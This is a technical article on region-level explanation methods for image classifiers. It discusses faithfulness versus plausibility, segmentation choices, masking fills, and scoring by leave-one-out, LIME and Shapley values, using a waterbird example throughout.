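# Region-level explanations of vision models and their faithfulness

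## What a region-level explanation claims

A region-level explanation of a vision model divides an image into areas and states how much each area contributed to one of the model's outputs. It is usually shown as a coloured map over the image. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a region method of the same name, lists the main uses as debugging a prediction, inspecting a model for unfairness, and checking that a model has not learned to rely on something irrelevant.

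Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. It labels a picture of a gull over the sea "waterbird", and an explanation method highlights part of the picture. If the highlighted part is the gull, the natural reading is that the model relies on the bird and would also label a gull in a forest "waterbird". If it is the sea, the model has apparently learned to distinguish water from trees and would label the gull in the forest "landbird". Both models classify the original photograph correctly and would differ only on photographs where the bird and the background don't match.

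Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this situation in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It combines cut-out bird photographs with backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes. In the training images, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The background here is a spurious cue, which is image content that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The dataset remains in use, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a harsher version with no mismatched images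 in its training set.

The accuracy gap is good evidence that the background matters across a group of pictures. But it doesn't show whether the background mattered in any single picture, which a map is supposed to show.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A region is a set of pixels or image patches that the explanation treats as one unit. An attribution is the number or rank the explanation gives a region for its contribution to one model output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it matches what a person expects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to images. If a model identifies a gull from the sea around it, a map that highlights the gull is more plausible than one that highlights the sea, but it is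 unfaithful. It is arguably worse than no map, because it gives people false reassurance about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it get better at telling good outputs from bad, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model produced those outputs. Users' approval and performance therefore don't measure faithfulness. Overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the bird doesn't either, because the outline records where a person thinks the model ought to look.

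It is less clear how to measure faithfulness, because nobody can observe the model's true decision process and compare the explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies and some input will always expose the simplification. That seems right for a method as a whole, but a single map can still be completely wrong about a single region, as an experiment described below shows.

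A highlighted region need not have the property that the model predicts. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether people will take a screen element to be tappable. Text beside a button can receive a high attribution, even if the text itself is not tappable, because the model would no longer classify the button as tappable without that text. Likewise, highlighting on the sea in an image of a bird does not mean that the model mistook the sea for a bird.

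### Sufficient, necessary, or a cause

"This region mattered" can mean at least three things. Let f be the classifier, x the photograph and S a region. Write keep(x, S) for the picture in which S retains its pixels and a fill, such as black or blur, replaces everything else. Write drop(x, S) for the picture in which the fill replaces S alone. Then:

- S is sufficient if f(keep(x, S)) = f(x).
- S is necessary if f(drop(x, S)) ≠ f(x).

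Kelly and Chockler (2025) define both in essentially this way in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, and they also require that no smaller part of S pass the same test.

A region can easily be sufficient for an output without being necessary, or the reverse. In a photograph of two gulls, either gull may be enough for the model to output "waterbird", and then neither is necessary, because covering one leaves the other. If a model outputs "waterbird" only for a bird shape together with water, each is necessary, because covering it changes the output, but neither is sufficient alone. A map that gives each area its own number represents both cases badly. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the assumption behind such maps that the parts of an input contribute independently.

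The third meaning, that the region caused the output, is closest to what people usually read into a map. Kelly and Chockler take their definition of a cause from the theory of actual causation, which is used in philosophy and computer science. A set of pixels is an actual cause if changing it flips the output, possibly while certain other pixels are held at their actual values, and if no smaller set would do. In the two-gull photograph, the two gulls together meet this condition. Kelly and Chockler also count any part of a cause as a cause, so each gull is a cause even though neither is necessary. A simpler definition, that a cause is anything without which the output would have changed, is equivalent to necessity and would exclude both gulls.

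In a region-level explanation, "cause" refers to what produces the model's output, not to what happens in the world. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) state that they hold the trained model fixed, treat its input as the cause and its output as the effect, and leave real-world mechanisms aside. For example, the sea in an image of a gull may cause the model to output "waterbird", even though it isn't what makes the gull a waterbird.

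A small sufficient region does not show that the rest of the picture made no difference. Kelly and Chockler searched for sufficient pixel sets on three networks and three datasets, and the sets their own tool found averaged about 4% of the image. For one photograph of a wash basin, the sufficient pixels kept the label, but the network's confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. Matching the original confidence took about 53% of the image on average. Adding original pixels to a sufficient set can also change the label. In a picture of a ladybug, adding ten or twenty pixels (the paper gives both figures) changed the output to "eft", a young newt, although the network labels the whole picture "ladybug".

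Chen and colleagues use "region" to mean a set of possible inputs, such as all photographs with water in them, rather than an area of one photograph. They combine sufficiency and necessity in one score by multiplying how often inputs inside the set produce a given output by how often inputs outside it do not. For example, if a hypothetical model outputs "waterbird" for 90% of pictures with water and "landbird" for 40% of pictures without, the score for water is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. In a controlled example, they found that using one sample inside the set and one outside could give the wrong set a high score. A similar caution applies to judging an image region by a single removal.

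### Places in the picture and places in the network

All of this concerns pixels, whereas many maps start from features deep inside the network. How far the two correspond depends on the architecture.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map, and later layers filter the maps of earlier ones. Each value depends only on a limited area of the input, called its receptive field. The receptive field widens with depth. In a worked example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), three layers of 3×3 filters give a field of 7×7 pixels. Layers that shrink the grid widen the field faster. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* that in modern networks the whole image can affect every location of a deep feature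 map.

Pixels anywhere in a feature's receptive field can affect it, but those far from the centre often do so only weakly. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that pixels near the centre have many paths to the feature while pixels near the edge have very few, so influence falls off roughly as a bell curve. The theoretical field grows linearly with the number of layers, but the width of that curve grows only with the square root. For 48 plain 3×3 layers with uniform weights, the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of under 6 pixels, against a theoretical reach of 48 pixels in each direction.

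In vision transformers, a score drawn over a region is less certain to describe that region. These models cut the image into squares and keep one feature vector, a patch token, for each. In the standard setup, a 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel squares yields 196 patch tokens, plus an extra token that collects information about the whole image (*Thicker and Quicker*, 2025). Attention, the operation that mixes the tokens, lets any token draw on any other, however far apart they are. *Thicker and Quicker* also cites earlier findings that these models repurpose some patch tokens, which lose the content of their own square and store global information instead. Drawing such a token's score over its square marks a spot that had no special part in the decision.

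In the waterbird case, the feature vector at the gull's position may therefore contain information about the sea. A map that highlights the gull could be right about which vector the model weighted most but wrong about which pixels determined the output.

Conversely, a map can highlight pixels that had no influence on the prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a convolutional network after permanently cutting the connections from the bottom of its last feature maps to the output, so the lowest 54 rows of a 224-row image, 24% of its area, could not affect the prediction. The network still placed the right class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for an otherwise identical network without the cut. They then ran eight explanation methods on test images containing two animals of the same class, one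 of them in those rows. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, put about 22% of its map's strength there, and Eigen-CAM put more than half.

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number and adds up the results, so it highlights activity anywhere in a useful map, whether or not the later layers use it there. HiResCAM weights every location separately and scored zero in the strip, but it also left the lower 61% of the image blank. The part of that blank area above the strip, about 37% of the image, could still affect the output through the receptive fields of features higher up.

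### Why people group pixels

Single pixels make poor units even when the method computes attributions at the input. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed an artificial two-pixel "image" whose score peaks when both pixels have one particular value and drops sharply if either changes. The pixels matter equally, but the gradient, which measures how the score responds to tiny changes, is zero for both at the peak. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, sometimes assigned zero attribution to one pixel because of how the function behaved far from the peak. Sums over larger areas were steadier. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, positive and negative pixel attributions were scattered over both animals, but for the class "cat" their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

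Evidence in images is also redundant. A wing covers thousands of pixels that carry nearly the same information, so losing any one of them changes nothing. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) notes that splitting importance among near-duplicates can hide the signal or count it twice, so it scores whole groups instead. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove that for certain functions of correlated inputs, scoring groups can succeed where scoring single features must fail.

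People also find regions easier to understand, but that has no bearing on faithfulness. Grouping pixels into regions loses detail. If a region includes both the gull's feet and the water around them, it receives a single number, which doesn't show which of the two affected the model's output.

### Two families of method

Post hoc methods explain an already trained model without changing it, so they have the advantage of studying the model actually in use. The simplest method slides a grey patch across the image and records the class score at each position. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. Grad-CAM and XRAI are also post hoc but use gradients. A drawback of methods that alter the image is that each result is specific to the exact regions removed and how they were removed, as Kapishnikov and colleagues note. Even 20 regions allow more than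 a million combinations.

The other family of methods builds the regions into the model. PDiscoFormer, which Aniraj et al. build on, learns to divide an image into a fixed number of object parts plus background, using only class labels and some built-in assumptions about the shape of parts. The model pools the features inside each part, and the pooling weights serve as the explanation. You et al. instead run a pretrained network separately on each group of patches that their model selects, then add up the results with a learned weight for each group.

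You and your colleagues call such an explanation faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would want that tested, because they hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence like any other. They recall that attention weights were also considered inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this. Faithfulness depends largely on where in the model the selection happens. PDiscoFormer selects after the network has processed the whole image (late masking), so a part's features may already contain information from its surroundings, which is a form of leakage. You and your colleagues mask the image before the predicting network receives it (early masking), which prevents that form of leakage.

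To explain a finished model, an analyst first cuts the image into regions, then removes some of them, scores the regions or searches for the few that produce the output, tests whether the result is faithful, and only then uses it to judge the model. Models with learned regions do the cutting and scoring themselves, but their maps need the same testing. Mistakes in early steps affect the later ones. If the gull and the sea end up in one region, no later score can separate them, and if the fill happens to look like water, replacing the sea with it changes very little.

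## Dividing the image and removing regions

An analyst who probes a trained model by removing regions has to choose how to divide the image and what to replace each removed region with. Both choices affect the explanation map, even when the model and image stay the same.

### Ways to cut an image

The simplest way to divide an image is into a grid of equal squares. The grid is the same whatever the image contains, so it does not follow the edges of objects. In a photo of a gull against water, squares along the bird's outline contain both feathers and water, and the rest of the gull is spread over many squares. Neighbouring squares carry much the same evidence, so removing one at a time may barely change the model's output, and the resulting map can be almost blank over a bird that the model relies on.

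Superpixels are irregular patches of similar colour. SLIC, a common algorithm, groups pixels that are close together and alike in colour, and LIME's standard implementation uses similar algorithms. This works well when the evidence follows colour edges, as with a dark bird on pale water. But a white gull in front of surf may share a region with the surf, and a black-and-white bird may be split into several regions.

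In *Less Is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the image into a grid and group the squares into regions using a saliency map from an existing attribution method. The map gives each location a value for its importance to a class. They rank the squares by this value and fill the regions in order, so the top-ranked squares form one region and the next few form another. With a 14×14 grid and 28 regions, for example, each region would hold seven squares, which need not touch. This concentrates the evidence ranked strongest by the earlier method in a few regions, but it assumes that the ranking is roughly right. If a square of gull and a square of sea have similar values, they can end up in the same region. Saliency maps can also be badly wrong, as with the strip that Grad-CAM highlighted although it had no connection to the output, and regions based on such a map will contain the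 same error.

A segmentation model draws outlines around objects and their parts. The usual choice is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which can divide a whole photograph without human help. Using it assumes that the classifier's evidence comes in the same units that people would outline. This assumption fits a gull against the sea much better than it fits texture, lighting or the line of the horizon. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a newer version that accepts a short noun phrase or an example image and returns a separate mask for every matching object. An analyst could request "bird" and "water", but would get regions only for the cues they had thought of.

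### Two methods that use Segment Anything

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replace LIME's superpixels with SAM regions and call the method DSEG-LIME. They prompt SAM with a grid of 32 points per side, discard regions smaller than 500 pixels, and arrange the rest in a tree. A region that lies mostly inside another becomes its child, so a car is the parent of its doors and windscreen. The first explanation uses only the top level of the tree, and any pixels without a region join the nearest region. An analyst who wants more detail can split the highest-scoring regions into their children and score again.

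These steps save a lot of work, but they can miss evidence. A watermark smaller than about 22×22 pixels never gets a region of its own. If one part of a large region supports the prediction and another part counts against it, the whole region may score near zero, in which case the method will not split it.

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using the convolutional network EfficientNetB4. They tuned four older segmenters to produce a similar number of regions, about 21 per image on average. With ordinary LIME, removing the highlighted SAM regions changed the prediction in 72 images, compared with 33 to 44 for the older segmenters. Keeping only the highlighted SAM regions preserved the prediction in 77 images, slightly fewer than the 79 for Watershed, an older algorithm.

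The highlighted SAM regions were also somewhat larger (0.17 on the paper's size measure, against 0.12 to 0.15), and covering more of a picture is more likely to change the output, whatever the covered area contains. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because SLIC's explanations measured 0.15 and changed only 39 predictions. But when Knab and colleagues removed regions one by one in order of importance, ordinary LIME scored worse with SAM than with SLIC (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), although three variants of LIME scored better with SAM.

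In a study, 87 participants gave the SAM explanations an average rating of 4.16 out of 5 and those from the next best segmenter 3.25. These ratings are evidence only of plausibility, as Knab and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) also take their regions from SAM, but score them with Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that region to different combinations of the others. Running the original network, a ResNet-50, on enough combinations took more than 24 hours for one image, so they train a small substitute network for each image. Its input is a list of which regions are present, and it reuses the original network's final layer. With the substitute, processing an image took about four minutes.

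On ImageNet their method had an insertion score of 83.4, compared with 76.6 for the best alternative, LIME on superpixels. (The insertion score is high when adding back the top-ranked regions quickly restores the prediction.) Its deletion score, which should be low, was 23.8, only slightly better than the next-best method's 25.3.

This comparison changes both the regions and the scoring. In separate runs, Sun and colleagues kept the SAM regions but replaced their substitute network with a linear one. The insertion score fell from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO, another photograph collection, so a good part of the advantage seems to come from the scoring.

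Sun and colleagues saw signs that SAM segments images less well in some visual domains, and they expect poor segmentation to lead to poor explanations. Knab and colleagues note that traditional segmenters may do better than SAM when identifying the meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

### What a merged region hides

Suppose a model's score for "waterbird" is 0.9 on the original photograph and 0.1 when the evidence it needs is missing, and that filling in removed regions has no side effects. One segmenter puts the gull and the water in a single region, while another separates them. The table shows how far the score falls after each removal for four imaginary models.

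| What the model needs for "waterbird" | Remove gull and water as one region | Remove gull only | Remove water only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The water | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Either one | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The joined region gets the same 0.8 for all four models, even though no two of them would give the same pair of answers for a gull in a forest and a crow over the sea. The analyst can distinguish the models by using separate regions. But for the model that needs only one of the two regions, no matter which, the analyst has to remove both together as well as each alone, as with the earlier photograph of two gulls.

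A finer cut would also separate the gull's feet from its body, or the waves from the shoreline, but it increases the number of possible combinations of kept and removed regions. Knab and colleagues used 256 altered copies per image, which for 21 regions covers roughly one in 8,000 of the combinations. A 14×14 grid has 196 squares and about 10^59 combinations. Each small piece also tends to matter less on its own, so its effect is harder to distinguish from sampling noise. Knab and colleagues point out that LIME becomes unstable on images with many regions, and that repeated runs can produce contradictory explanations of the same image.

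Splitting only the highest-scoring regions is a sensible compromise. If 20 coarse regions each had five parts, splitting them all would produce 100 regions, whereas splitting the top two would add only ten. This works as long as the coarse scores are a good guide to where the detail matters, but they aren't always, as in the example of the model that needs either the gull or the water.

### What to put in the gap

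A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an analyst can't leave a region out. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) separate three effects of painting over a region: the original content disappears, a new colour appears, and the painted area has a shape of its own. Only the loss of content is supposed to affect the score.

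The crudest way to remove a region is to fill it with black. Filling it with grey, the average colour of the training images, is usually milder. Knab and colleagues instead filled each removed region with its own mean colour when generating their LIME explanations. This avoids a harsh contrast, but it turns a blue sea into a flat blue area, which a model might still treat as water.

Blurring or adding noise changes the image less because much of the original information survives, but for the same reason it doesn't really test removal. A model that relies entirely on a gull may give the same output when the gull is blurred. Balasubramanian and Feizi make the general point that partial changes measure sensitivity to a small disturbance, which can be low even when the model depends heavily on the region.

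Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with realistic content. The result looks much more like an ordinary photograph, but it can restore the evidence that was removed. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's example, if a dog's snout is removed and the rest of the dog is visible, the most likely completion is another snout. Similarly, an inpainting model would probably fill a hole in the sea with more sea, and the map would wrongly show the sea as irrelevant. A realistic fill may also need a separate generative model, which can take a lot of compute to train.

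Training images rarely contain large black rectangles or flat grey silhouettes, so training does little to determine how a network responds to them, and they may raise its score for some class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies the errors this causes in methods that remove features. One of its findings, as summarised by Balasubramanian and Feizi, is that masking random 16×16-pixel squares makes ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, more likely to output "maze" or "crossword". An analyst who masked a gull's feathers this way and recorded only the falling score for "gull" could attribute the whole fall to the missing feathers, when the pattern of squares caused part of it.

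### Layer masking in convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi proposed layer masking, which excludes removed pixels from the calculation at every layer instead of replacing them once at the input. The network carries a mask alongside its feature maps, with 1 for visible locations and 0 for removed ones. Before each convolution, it sets the removed locations to zero. It then fills a narrow band along the edge of the gap with the average of the neighbouring visible values, and repeats this until the band is as wide as the filter. Without the band, the abrupt change from image to zeros would activate the edge-detecting filters.

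After the convolution, any output location computed from at least one visible value is marked visible in the new mask. Near the end of the network, an ordinary ResNet averages each feature map over all its locations. Layer masking divides this average by the fraction of locations that are visible. If a quarter of the locations are visible, the plain average would be about a quarter of its normal size, and the division restores it.

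They tested this on a ResNet-50 by removing more and more of each ImageNet photograph and plotting the accuracy. The figures below are areas under that curve, so a higher number means the network kept its accuracy for longer as regions were removed. "Most salient first" means they started with the regions most important to the class according to a separate set of saliency maps.

| Regions and order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
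|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 squares, random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| 16×16 squares, most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| SLIC superpixels, random | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| SLIC superpixels, most salient first | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.294 |

When removed squares were filled with black, removing squares at random lowered accuracy more than removing the most important ones first. The opposite would be expected if the loss of content caused the drop. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the result to the pattern of the black squares, because scattered squares resemble a maze, whereas the salient squares tend to lie together and leave one solid patch. With layer masking, removing the most important squares first lowered accuracy more, as expected. SLIC regions gave the expected result with every fill, so the effect of a fill depends on how the image is divided. A fill that is acceptable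 for large, connected regions may be useless for scattered squares.

With layer masking, the network's accuracy stayed above 70% when half of the 16×16 squares were removed at random. High accuracy alone does not prove that a removal method is good, since a light blur would also preserve it. The result is more convincing for layer masking because, unlike a blur, it discards the pixels.

A second experiment examined the shape of the mask, since a hole in the exact outline of a pair of sunglasses still shows that sunglasses were there. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked objects along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners of the image. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour but no longer outlines the object. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise somewhat with any fill, and the useful comparison is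 between fills. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the rearranged mask, which suggests that the mask's shape revealed the least about the object under this method.

For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference between the two masks was much smaller with black and grey fills. The outline was informative, and the fill was close to the object's usual colour, often black for sunglasses and grey for obelisks. An analyst might conclude that the network recognises sunglasses from the face around them, when it was actually using their silhouette. The opposite error also occurred with a black fill, when the network often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse", which would lead the analyst to underestimate how much the rest of the picture contributed. Masks can carry class information into benchmarks in the same way.

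Some networks are trained on images with grey patches, because random erasing is a common way to make training data more varied. A ResNet-50 trained this way handled grey fill much better, but it still appeared to use the mask's outline for some classes, including sunglasses.

The fill also affected the explanations. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME on 512 images with each fill, then greyed out the 20 regions that LIME ranked highest and measured the remaining accuracy, which should be low if the ranking is good. With 16×16 squares, accuracy was 70.1% for rankings made with black fill, 60.9% with grey and 33.4% with layer masking. Greying out the regions should, if anything, have favoured the rankings made with grey. Layer masking also agreed better with outlines of the object, but that is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

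Layer masking requires access to the network's internals and a masked version of each type of layer. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) develops this approach further for convolutional networks. It combines SAM regions with a masking technique specific to these networks to reduce the noise that ordinary fills introduce.

### Dropping tokens from a transformer

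A vision transformer can process a shortened list of patch tokens, so an analyst can remove a region by deleting its tokens and running the network on the rest, without filling the gap. The analyst must delete the tokens before the first attention layer, where they begin to mix. Jain and colleagues argued that deleting tokens represents missing content more naturally and makes model debugging more reliable.

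Dropping tokens can remove only whole patches. A SAM outline or a superpixel will usually cut through some patches, and the analyst must decide whether to drop one that is half gull and half sea. Layer masking can follow an outline to the pixel. A square grid aligned with the patches also avoids the problem, but it ignores the objects. When tokens are dropped, the remaining ones keep their position information, so the network could in principle still respond to the shape of the gap.

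*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked images that transformers classify correctly after dropping the masked tokens, while a ResNet-50 given the masked pixels outputs a plausible but wrong class. These examples don't measure how common the difference is.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give reasons to doubt that the architecture alone solves the problem. They trained a standard transformer, ViT-B16, on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, and blacked out up to 15 of every 16 patches. In one scan, covering irrelevant patches changed the output from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

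To measure such shifts over a whole dataset, they compare how often the model outputs each class before and after random removal. If P(c) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and Q(c) is the share after removal, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

bias = Σ Q(c) × ln(Q(c) / P(c))

A model that predicts two classes equally often on intact images but splits 90 to 10 after regions are removed has a bias of about 0.37. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero.

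On one of the three imaging datasets, the unmodified transformer had a bias of 0.170. Filling with the average colour reduced it to 0.097. Changing the transformer's attention so that it ignored the masked patches, following Jain and colleagues, reduced the bias only to 0.150, which is surprising because this method is meant to avoid the fill altogether.

The measure itself may explain part of the skew towards "healthy". If random removal covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable output for what remains, so even a model that ignored missing patches perfectly would shift towards it. This can't explain all of the skew, because Sridhar and colleagues found that it persisted when they avoided removing the central patches, where tumours are most likely. They also say that nobody yet knows how the type of data and the architecture jointly affect the bias. Results for everyday photographs may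 not carry over to scans, which differ much less from one another.

Their own remedy, MCal, leaves the transformer unchanged and adds a linear correction to its output scores. They train the correction so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the model's original prediction for the intact image. MCal reduced the bias to 0.009 on the same dataset. Fine-tuning the whole model on masked images also reduced the bias, to between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three datasets.

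Both remedies can make an explanation less faithful. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a retrained model is only a proxy for the one the analyst wanted to explain. A linear correction changes the model much less, but the explanation still describes the corrected model. The correction is also trained to reproduce the original prediction, even when the mask covers the decisive evidence. It could therefore hide some real effects of removal along with the artificial ones.

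The size of the squares also seems to matter in newer comparisons. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masks regions in the inputs of a ResNet and a vision transformer. Masking task-relevant regions lowered accuracy more than random masking did for every combination of dataset and model except the ResNet on ISIC2019. On a finer 56×56 grid, however, random masking sometimes lowered accuracy more, which the paper treats as a possible sign that the masked images were too unlike the training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw the same reversal with scattered black squares.

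### What to record

A map from a removal method is hard to interpret or reproduce unless the paper reports the segmenter, the number of regions and the fill. The paper should also give the segmenter's settings, including the minimum region size and how leftover pixels were handled. For example, the main LIME runs in Knab and colleagues' study used SAM with 32 prompt points per side and a minimum region size of 500 pixels, and assigned leftover pixels to the nearest region. The runs used about 21 regions per image and 256 altered copies, and filled each removed region with its mean colour.

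For a transformer, the analyst should also record whether they changed pixels or dropped tokens, and how they treated patches that cross a region boundary. It helps to know whether the model was trained on images with erased patches, since that affects how unusual a grey fill is for it.

An analyst can repeat the explanation with a second fill and a second segmenter. If the sea gets a high attribution with black fill and almost none with layer masking, the black fill probably explains the difference. Removing the same number of random regions provides a baseline. If removing random regions damages the prediction more than removing the highlighted ones, the analyst should check the fill before drawing any conclusion about the model.

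## Scoring the regions of a finished model

After dividing the image and choosing a fill, an analyst has to score each region. Most methods start from the same quantity, v(S), which is the model's score for a class when only the regions in the set S are visible, minus its score when the fill covers the whole image. A fully covered image then has v = 0, and v(N), where N is the set of all regions, is how much the full photograph adds to that score. Methods differ in which combinations of regions they try and in how they turn the results into one number per region.

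Two of the imaginary waterbird models from the earlier table make good test cases, with the gull as region A and the water as region B. Both models score 0.9 on the full photograph and 0.1 on a blank one, so v(AB) = 0.8. In the either-one model, either region alone is enough for the full score, so v(A) = v(B) = 0.8. In the both-needed model, neither region has any effect alone, so v(A) = v(B) = 0.

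### Removing or keeping one region

Leave-one-out scoring removes a single region and records how far the score falls:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes one run of the model per region, plus one for the intact image, and each score is a direct measurement. In the both-needed model, the gull and the water each get 0.8. In the either-one model, each gets 0 because the other region is enough to support the prediction. The map would be blank, even though the model is 90% confident and relies only on these two regions.

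Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PAMI*, do the reverse. They keep one part of the image sharp, blur everything else, and take the model's probability for the class as the score of that part. The parts come either from a circular window that slides across the image six pixels at a time or from four superpixel algorithms, each run at several settings. Because a pixel belongs to many parts, its final value is an average:

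map(p) = average of f(x_j) over all parts j that contain pixel p

Here x_j is the image with only part j left sharp. Shi and colleagues argue that leave-one-out overlooks parts of an object whenever the remaining parts are enough for the model. The either-one model supports this, since keeping only the gull or only the water sharp gives v = 0.8. But in the both-needed model, each region now scores 0. PAMI assumes that networks mostly collect evidence from separate local areas, which isn't true of a model that needs a bird shape together with water.

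On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, PAMI with superpixels had an insertion score of 0.597, compared with 0.574 for a sliding occlusion patch. The insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image, which is close to how PAMI computes its scores, so the test suits the method. On COCO, PAMI scored 0.329, about the same as RISE (0.331), an older method that averages many random masks.

For some models, both approaches miss regions that matter. Suppose an image has three regions and any two of them are enough for the model to make its prediction. Removing one leaves two, so the prediction doesn't change, and keeping only one is never enough. Every region therefore scores 0 under both methods. To detect their influence, a method has to measure the effect of adding a region when some but not all of the others are present.

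### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, try random combinations and fit a straight-line model to the results. For an image, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, and describe each altered copy by a list z′ with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every one that is greyed out.
2. Draw many random lists, build the corresponding images z, and record the model's probability f(z) for one class.
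3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original image x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks.
4. Select K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.
5. For those K, find the coefficients w that minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)².

The coefficients are the region scores. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, note that the default segmenter is the quickshift algorithm. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies. Each fit covers only one class, as *LIMEtree* (2020) points out, so an analyst asking why the model chose "waterbird" over "landbird" has to compare two separate fits.

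For the two gull-and-water models, the scores depend on the weights in step 3. If all four possible pictures have equal weight, and the fit includes a constant term as regression software normally does, the gull and the water get 0.4 each in both models. Only the constant differs (0.3 for either-one, −0.1 for both-needed), and a heat map doesn't show it. If instead the intact picture has weight 1, each picture with one region has weight 0.5, and the blank picture has weight 0.1, the scores become 0.16 each in the either-one model and 0.64 each in the both-needed model. Concentrating the weight near the original image moves LIME towards leave-one-out. Two analysts who choose different widths can therefore get different scores for the same model, image and regions.

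Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that a straight line may fit badly even close to the image, and they suggest telling the user how good the fit is. With equal weights, the line misses all four pictures by 0.2 in both models. From this error, the analyst can tell that the regions interact, but not how. Ribeiro and colleagues also give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain.

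### Shapley values

A Shapley value averages a region's effect over every combination of the other regions. With n regions,

φ_i = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n × C(n−1, |S|))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Each set size therefore counts equally. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members, and the values always add up to v(N). For two regions it reduces to

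φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

This is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4 in the either-one model and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 in the both-needed model. The water also gets 0.4 in both models. The table also includes the model that needs any two of three regions. Each cell has one number because all the regions of a model get the same score in these examples.

| Scoring method | Either one is enough | Both are needed | Any two of three are enough |
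|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Keep one | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

Unlike the two single-region methods, Shapley values never miss the regions here. But they give the either-one and both-needed models identical maps, even though these models behave differently on new photographs. For a gull in a forest, the either-one model would output "waterbird" and the both-needed model would not. An analyst therefore can't tell from a score of 0.4 whether the region is sufficient, necessary or neither. A leave-one-out score of 0 also doesn't show that the model ignored the region.

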